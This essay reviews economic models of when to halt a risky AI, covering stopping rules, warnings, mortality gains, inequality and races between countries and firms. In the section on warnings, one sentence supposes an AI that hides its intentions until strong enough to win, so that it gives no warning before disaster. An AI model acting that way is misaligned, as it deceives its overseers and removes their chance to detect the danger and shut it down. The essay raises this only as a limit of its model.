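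The harms in this model are general losses and don't include an event that ends the future. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments premature, because stronger systems have since caused no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. That reasoning is reasonable for harms that grow visibly with scale, but for extinction it partly infers safety from the lack of a disaster so far.

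### Warnings short of extinction

Learning from use could still help Jones's planner if a dangerous AI tended to cause smaller accidents before a fatal one. Suppose the AI with a 2 percent hazard also has a 20 percent annual hazard of producing an unmistakable, non-fatal warning, while a harmless AI never produces one. Suppose also that society halts the AI at the first warning.

The planner with γ = 2 now starts at once and continues indefinitely unless a warning comes. The programme is worth 315, compared with 304 for the blind five-year run and 321 for the perfect test. The total risk is 4.5 percent, slightly below that of the blind run, because in ten cases out of eleven a dangerous AI produces a warning before it kills anyone.

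Warnings can justify starting an AI that the planner would otherwise refuse. If the dangerous version has a hazard of 4 percent, the average hazard on the first day is 2 percent, above the usual limit of 1.67 percent. But if warnings arrive at a rate of 20 percent a year, starting is worth 304 and refusing is worth 300. Warnings would have to be at least about four times as frequent as extinction for starting to be worthwhile. The planner starts the AI in order to learn, as the pessimist does in Gans's model, but this model includes extinction.

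It also requires people to recognise a warning, act on it immediately and succeed in switching the AI off. The planner in this example never restarts, whereas OpenAI resumed work on its frontier models after its 11-day pause. An AI that could hide its intentions until it was strong enough to win would give no warning, and the planner could again learn about the hazard only from having survived so far.

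## Longer lives and larger populations as reasons to run longer

So far, higher consumption has been the AI's only benefit. But Jones points out that an AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year would surely also produce new medicines. Saving lives makes up for extinction risk much better than wealth does.

For a planner with γ = 2, a 1 percent risk of extinction lowers expected welfare by 1 percent. To make up for this, consumption has to rise by 6.5 percent at today's living standards, and by 25 percent once people consume three times as much as today. Above about 14 times today's consumption, no increase is enough, because people already have more than 99 percent of the highest possible welfare. Adding about 1 percent to the number of people alive makes up for the risk at any level of consumption.

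Jones describes ordinary deaths and extinction risk as "in the same units". If people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year and the AI halves it, a 0.5 percent annual risk of extinction brings their total risk back to 1 percent, so any growth leaves them better off.

### The stopping rule with a growing population

Suppose the population is constant without the AI and grows at a rate n while the AI runs, because fewer people die or more are born. After the halt it stays at its new size. Expected welfare in the basic model becomes

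EU(T) = exp(−δT) × (N × exp(nT) / ρ) × u(c0 × exp(gT)).

The hazard and population growth combine into exp(−(δ − n)T), so δ − n takes the place of δ in the stopping rule:

v(c*) = g/(δ − n).

Halving a 1 percent death rate without changing the birth rate raises population growth, n, from zero to 0.5 percent a year. At 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, the planner stops when a year of life is worth 20 years of consumption instead of 10. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life is v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 20 when consumption has tripled. That takes ln(3)/0.10, or 11 years, compared with 4.5 years when the population is constant.

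| Population growth during the run | Best run, γ = 1 | Best run, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 years | 4.5 years | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 73 years | 7.2 years | 6.9% |
| 0.5% | 140 years | 11 years | 10.4% |
| 0.75% | 340 years | 18 years | 16% |
| 1% or more | For ever | For ever | 100% |

Once the population growth rate n reaches the extinction rate δ, the planner never stops, whatever the curvature, because the expected number of people alive no longer falls as the run gets longer and those people keep getting richer. If both rates are 1 percent, humanity has a 0.7 percent chance of surviving 500 years, and its population would then be 148 times today's. The expected population is therefore the same as today's, so this planner doesn't count the likely extinction as a loss.

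These results depend on population growth stopping when the AI is halted. If the AI had already found treatments that kept the population growing at the same rate afterwards, n would drop out of the rule and the run with γ = 2 would again last 4.5 years. Additional lives are a reason to run the AI longer only if they depend on it continuing to run. Bostrom also expects AI systems just short of human level to lower death rates slowly, because new treatments need clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. A run of a few years might end before many patients benefited.

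### How longer lives change Jones's cutoffs

Jones studies longer lives in his all-or-nothing model, where the ordinary death rate of 1 percent a year makes up half of the planner's 2 percent discount rate, r. An AI that halves the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and lowers r to 1.5 percent.

With γ = 2, welfare over all future years adds up to 7/r − 1/(r + g). This total is 325 without the AI and 458 with 10 percent growth and the lower death rate, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. The table shows his results for 10 percent growth and for a singularity that immediately makes consumption infinite.

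| Curvature γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate unchanged | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ of 2 or 3, longer lives account for nearly all of the higher cutoffs. With γ = 2, an AI that halved the death rate but left growth at 2 percent would still justify a risk of 25.8 percent.

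However, Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so the lower death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. His formula includes only the difference between the birth and death rates. If people had fewer children as they lived longer, so that the population grew no faster than before, the cutoff with γ = 2 would fall from 29 percent back to 4.9 percent, even though everybody lived twice as long. The planner adds up years of life and gives them no extra weight when one person lives them instead of two.

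### Why patience can raise the acceptable risk

Giving more weight to the future lowers the cutoff if the AI only makes people richer. When Jones cuts the discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent, the cutoff for a singularity with γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate does. As in the basic model with ordinary growth, a patient planner has more to lose from extinction and less reason to get rich sooner.

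If the AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30 to 91 percent. Lower mortality takes half a percentage point off the discount rate in both cases. Cutting the discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent makes a constant stream of future welfare worth a third more, while cutting it from 0.55 to 0.05 percent makes the stream worth 11 times as much. With γ = 3 the cutoff is also 91 percent, and with γ = 1.01 it is 99 percent.

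Jones gives another example to show that this result does not depend on permanently faster population growth. In it, the same number of people are born each year, everybody lives for a fixed time and the planner does not discount the future. Doubling the length of life then doubles the population, which justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

The example shows that longer lives can justify large risks without endless population growth, but it doesn't support a cutoff of 91 percent. If the number of births each year stays constant in the main model too, the population gradually doubles after the death rate halves, then stops growing. Under this assumption, with γ = 2 and a discount rate of 0.55 percent, the cutoff for a singularity is 34 percent. At the original 2 percent discount rate, the cutoff for 10 percent growth falls less, from 29 to 21 percent.

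### Bostrom's argument from people now alive

Bostrom arrives at an even higher threshold without counting future people at all. He starts from the observation that everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough, and that about 170,000 people die every day. With a successful launch, the 40 years that people now have left on average would become about 1,400, because their death rate would stay at about 0.07 percent a year. Launching the superintelligence raises their life expectancy if the risk of extinction, x, satisfies

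(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97 percent.

If medicine made less progress, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall from 97 to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life also became twice as good. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year would also lower the threshold, from 97 to 44 percent, because a life expectancy of 40 years would have a present value of about 18 years and one of 1,400 years only about 33.

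People may also value extra years less as their lives get longer. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. His middle estimate of this effect, taken from health economics, lowers the undiscounted threshold only to about 93 percent. But nobody has had to choose between living 500 years and living 1,400, so applying the estimate to such long lives is a large extrapolation from ordinary lifespans.

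The main objection is that extinction would also prevent all future generations. Suppose humanity would last another 10,000 years at its present size without the AI, and that the only benefit of a successful launch would be 1,360 more years of life for each person now alive. The highest acceptable risk would then be 1,360/11,360, or 12 percent. If humanity would otherwise last 100,000 years, the limit would be 1.3 percent. These limits would be higher if the AI also improved the lives of future people or protected them from other dangers, which Bostrom thinks it could do.

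In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom postponed the analysis of future generations even though his earlier work had emphasised them. He adds that most people would reject a large risk of extinction in return for a thousand-year life, and that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper argues that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably died out. Another commenter replies that most people do care mainly about themselves and their existing family and friends.

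Bostrom answers that he wouldn't defend a sole focus on existing people as the correct view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. The 97 percent figure therefore describes life expectancy and is a weak guide to how much risk a society should accept. Concern for living people can also support caution. In his 2025 paper, Jones finds that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he places no value on future generations.

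### Is extinction worse than the sum of the deaths?

Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The formula therefore favours a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people if the other 3 percent then live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 42 years. Most people would find this horrifying, but it is arguably better than a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Jones's model also treats the certain death of a share of humanity as equal to the same percentage chance of extinction, but he accepts that treating them differently could lower his cutoffs.

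Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain why people might treat the risk of their own death differently from the risk of human extinction. For a purely selfish person, dying alone and dying with everybody else are equally bad. Someone who cares about their descendants can partly make up for the risk of their own death by having children, but extinction would kill the children too. Suppose births exactly replace deaths, and a family values its descendants' consumption as much as its own. The family then discounts the future only for the risk of extinction.

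Growiec and Prettner also vary the weight given to a larger population, from full weight to none. If added people get half weight in Jones's basic model, population growth of 0.5 percent has the same effect as growth of 0.25 percent at full weight, and the run with γ = 2 shortens from 11 years to 7.2. If only average welfare matters, the run lasts 4.5 years.

A planner could also treat extinction as k times as bad as losing the same people one by one. The stopping rule is then

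v(c*) = g/(kδ − n).

The case for a longer run is quite fragile, since it disappears if extinction is 1.5 times as bad as the sum of the deaths (k = 1.5). With γ = 2, a 1 percent hazard and 0.5 percent population growth, that value of k cancels the effect of the larger population and shortens the run to 4.5 years. A k of 2 shortens it to 11 months.

The blogger harsimony reasons that an AI able to double lifespans could surely change birth rates as well. But when the model lets the AI raise population growth directly, the acceptable risk rises linearly with the growth rate, until society would accept certain extinction. So harsimony changes the model to make each addition to the population worth less than the one before.

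Even if a single gamble seems reasonable, harsimony warns that a society that repeatedly applies the rule "ensures ruin". A planner who counts only the number of people would accept a 49 percent risk of extinction in exchange for doubling the population, because the expected population rises by 2 percent. After ten such gambles, the expected population is 22 percent larger, but the chance that anyone is alive is 0.12 percent. With γ above 1, gambles for higher consumption become less attractive as people get richer, but doubling the population is worth as much the tenth time as the first.

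harsimony then replaces the size of the population with its logarithm, and finally with a function that flattens even faster. The examples combine a singularity with a rise in population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The planner accepts a 52 percent risk when every person counts equally, 36 percent with the logarithm and 8 percent with the flattest function. Jones's original model with a halved death rate gives 30 percent.

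The 36 percent figure is unreliable because it depends on the units used for population. To simplify the algebra, harsimony sets the starting population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, and also gives extinction a value of zero. This makes today's population worth no more than extinction, which exaggerates the benefit of adding to it. If the calculation started with 8 billion people, doubling the population would raise its logarithm by only 3 percent.

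The 8 percent figure uses today's population. At that size, extra people add almost nothing to welfare in this version, so the figure mostly reflects the value of infinite consumption. That explains why it is close to the 7.1 percent that Jones finds for a singularity with γ = 2 and no change in the death rate.

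## Disagreement and rivalry over when to stop

People who agree on the growth rate, the hazard and the curvature of utility can still disagree about when to stop the AI, because their starting incomes differ. The stopping rule, v(c*) = g/δ, sets the level of consumption at which to stop. At 10 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard, that level is about $2.2 million a year with logarithmic utility and $63,000 with γ = 2. Poorer people take longer to reach it, so they want a longer run. Jones notes that people with low incomes would be more willing to gamble with their lives for higher living standards. The table shows the run each person would choose.

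| Consumption today | Preferred run, γ = 1 | Preferred run, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (half the average) | 47 years | 11 years |
| $40,000 (the average) | 40 years | 4.5 years |
| $60,000 | 36 years | 6 months |
| $80,000 (double the average) | 33 years | 0 |
| $400,000 (ten times the average) | 17 years | 0 |

Halving someone's income adds about seven years to how long they want to run the AI, because consumption takes that long to double at 10 percent growth. Even the very rich want to run it for many years if utility is logarithmic, but they don't want to run it at all if γ = 2.

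At a 2 percent hazard, the average American would not run the AI. Someone who consumes half as much would also refuse under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), but would run it for 5.4 years if γ = 2. Halving consumption lowers the value of a year of life from 6 to 5.3 under logarithmic utility and to 2.5 if γ = 2. A higher γ therefore makes rich people more reluctant to start the AI and poor people less reluctant.

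A planner who adds up everyone's welfare has to compromise between rich and poor. Suppose half the population consumes $20,000 a year and the other half $60,000. With γ = 2, the planner runs the AI for 7.4 years, compared with 4.5 years if everyone consumed $40,000. Compared with never building the AI, this raises the poorer half's expected welfare from 5 to 5.6 but lowers the richer half's from 6.3 to 6.2.

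These figures assume that the AI raises every income by 10 percent a year. If the gains are concentrated, each person's own growth rate replaces g in the rule, so whether rich or poor people want the longer run depends on who gets the gains. Suppose the income of someone on $20,000 grows by only 2 percent a year, while that of an investor on $80,000 grows by 20 percent. The poorer person would refuse the AI under either utility function. The investor would run it for 67 years with logarithmic utility and two years with γ = 2.

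### What one country can achieve by halting

No government can choose a stopping date for the whole world. Suppose n equally rich countries each run their own AI, which contributes δ/n to a hazard that everyone shares. Each country's growth comes only from its own AI. By halting, a country removes only its own part of the hazard, so it stops when

v(c*) = n × g/δ.

The table shows the result for 10 percent growth and a combined hazard of 1 percent a year.

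| Countries deciding separately | Run length, γ = 1 | Run length, γ = 2 | Total risk, γ = 2 | Expected welfare, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 6.08 |
| 2 | 140 years | 11 years | 10.4% | 5.97 |
| 5 | 440 years | 20 years | 18% | 5.63 |
| 10 | 940 years | 27 years | 23% | 5.31 |

If neither country uses the AI, the outcome is worth 6. With γ = 2, even two countries that decide separately when to stop end up slightly worse off than that. Both would gain if they both stopped after 4.5 years, but if only one did, the other would still prefer to continue until year 11.

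The problem is worse if all the danger comes from the world's most advanced AI. In that case, if two countries have equally advanced AI, one country halting alone does not reduce the danger, so halting is worthwhile only if it leads the other to halt too.

### Two firms in a race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study this problem with two competing firms. Both firms' technology advances at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall as its rival's improves. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard of a disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it stays constant or rises as that technology advances. Only developing the technology is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep earning profits safely.

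Suppose the firms are level and one of them considers advancing alone for a little longer. This would raise all its future profits by some percentage, but it would also risk losing them all. The firm therefore continues as long as its profits would grow faster than the hazard rate. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the two rates are equal. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too, because even a lead over a stationary competitor is no longer worth the risk.

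This ceiling applies to every equilibrium, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither firm can gain by changing its own. There is also a floor, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced. The firms may stop together at the ceiling, or one may stop earlier and the other continue alone to a point below the ceiling. They can't plan to stop together before the ceiling, because each would do better to let the other stop and then pull ahead.

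Fudenberg and Koh's rule can be applied to the version of Jones's model in which the hazard starts at 1 percent and both it and consumption grow by 10 percent a year. Suppose each year of development raises a firm's own profits by 10 percent and lowers its rival's by 5 percent. The floor and the ceiling then coincide, so both firms stop when the hazard reaches 10 percent, after ln(10)/0.10 ≈ 23 years. With a binding agreement, they would stop at a 5 percent hazard, because each firm's profits grow by only 5 percent a year when both advance. Fudenberg and Koh don't compare the firms with a planner who cares about the public.

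| Who decides | Stopping date | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with γ = 2 | 2.4 years | 2.7% |
| Planner with logarithmic utility | 4.4 years | 5.4% |
| Two firms with a binding agreement | 16 years | 33% |
| Two competing firms | 23 years | 59% |

Rivalry explains only seven of the extra years. Most of the gap arises because the firms count a disaster only as lost profits. A firm that maximises expected profits behaves as if v were always 1, whereas Jones's average American starts with a v of 6. A monopoly wouldn't help in this example, since a firm whose rival had never advanced would also continue for 23 years. If the hazard stayed at 1 percent, as in Jones's basic model, the firms would never stop, with or without an agreement.

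Rivalry matters more when a small lead wins a large share of the market. In one example from *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 per period and rises quickly. If the firms always split the market evenly, they stop after one period, at a total risk of 22 percent. If a one-period lead gives a firm 73 percent of the market, they stop after 1.9 to 3.5 periods, at a total risk of 44 to 78 percent.

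The results also depend on whether the hazard persists after the firms stop and on which firms add to it. If the hazard stayed at its peak after both firms stopped, they would have reason to stop only if continuing might raise it further, so a severe but constant hazard would not end the race. The model also assumes that a firm slightly behind the leader adds nothing to the hazard. If it did add something, its exit would make the race safer for the leader, and Fudenberg and Koh suspect this could encourage the leader to continue longer.

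### Slow news and distrust

A firm may take time to learn that its rival has stopped. During this delay, the firm that stopped falls further behind and remains exposed to the hazard. If the delay is too long, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, because neither firm gains by stopping first. If the delay is short enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. They may still overshoot the ceiling while each waits for the other to stop, but the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

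How short the delay must be to prevent a race until disaster depends on the hazard. In the paper's numerical example, such a race is an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 periods. But the hazard there is so high that the chance of disaster in a single period is 63 percent, which leaves little to gain from racing. If the hazard is instead 12 percent a year, the firms discount future profits at 10 percent, and development affects profits as in the earlier example, the longest delay that still prevents such a race is seven years.

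In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be irrational and never stop. With a 12 percent hazard and an average delay of two years, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium unless each believes there is at least a 53 percent chance that its rival is rational.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can keep rational firms from stopping. In the paper's high-hazard example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news takes three periods on average, rational firms can still coordinate by stopping at the same moment. If it takes one period, they can't, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes possible again only when the average delay falls to about half a period, which is short enough for a firm to risk stopping first.

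These results depend on firms being able to respond to each other, which earlier race models often leave out. In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, AI developers choose once how much safety to sacrifice for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, adds market structure to that game, according to Fudenberg and Koh. When developers choose only once, none can stop first in the hope that a rival will follow, so the speed of news doesn't matter.

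### Racers who stop once they are rich

Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft paper, puts people with Jones's preferences into a similar one-time race. Two teams choose how long to run their AI, and one has a head start of Δ years. The team with the larger total of head start and run length wins, and the loser's consumption is a fraction b below the winner's. The leader has to run its AI long enough that the other team would rather lose than catch up. With logarithmic utility, the other team gives up when

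v(c*) = −ln(1 − b) / (1 − exp(−δΔ)).

The numerator is the welfare gained by winning instead of losing. The denominator is the extra chance of extinction from running the AI for the Δ years needed to catch up. A longer run makes both teams richer, so v rises until winning is no longer worth that risk. The race therefore ends even at a constant hazard, unlike the race between firms that care only about profits.

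In Currie's example, growth is 10 percent, the hazard is 1 percent, the loser gets 30 percent less and the head start is 1.8 years. With logarithmic utility, the leader stops when v reaches 20, after about 140 years instead of the planner's 40, and humanity has a 25 percent chance of surviving. Expected welfare is 4.9, worse than the 6 from refusing the AI. With γ = 2, the leader stops after 13 years instead of the planner's 4.5. If the head start is at least 3.6 years, a leader with logarithmic utility can follow the planner's rule and still win.

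That last result is fragile because Currie's calculation includes the risk of the catch-up years but not the consumption they would add, although the draft defines the winner's payoff to include it. Including that consumption lengthens the race in the example from 140 years to about 240, and raises the head start needed for the planner's outcome from 3.6 years to about 29.

Currie also considers a trailing team that starts out poorer. Like poor people within a country, it values survival less relative to consumption, so it is willing to race for longer. A large lead usually still makes the race safer, but by less than if the teams were equally rich.

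### When a common rule would hold without enforcement

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote both men, show when firms could stop without such an agreement. Each firm must learn quickly that the other has stopped and trust the other to respond in kind. A firm left running its AI alone must also want to stop.

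The jointly preferred date of 16 years in the earlier example fails the last condition. The hazard at that date is 5 percent, but a firm that continued alone would increase its profits by 10 percent a year, so it would break the agreement. The logarithmic planner's date of 4.4 years would hold only if continuing alone raised profits by no more than about 1.6 percent a year. Taxes or profit-sharing could reduce the reward for pulling ahead, but they would have to remove most of it.

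Countries whose governments share Jones's preferences would find it easier to keep a common rule. Suppose two equally rich countries gain nothing merely from being ahead, and all the danger comes from the more advanced AI. If one country stops, the other still faces the whole 1 percent hazard while it keeps running its AI, so it follows the planner's rule. With γ = 2, both countries stop after 4.5 years, as long as each can see what the other is doing.

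If one country starts with half the other's consumption, it continues alone for another seven years, while the richer country bears the risk without further gain. If their populations are equal, the poorer country would agree to stop at the same time as the richer one for about $6,200 a year per person, and the richer country would be willing to pay up to about $25,000. Such a deal might need no outside enforcement if the poorer country could restart its AI whenever the payments ended. Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume can sustain an early halt when stopping is reversible, although they can also keep a race going beyond the ceiling.
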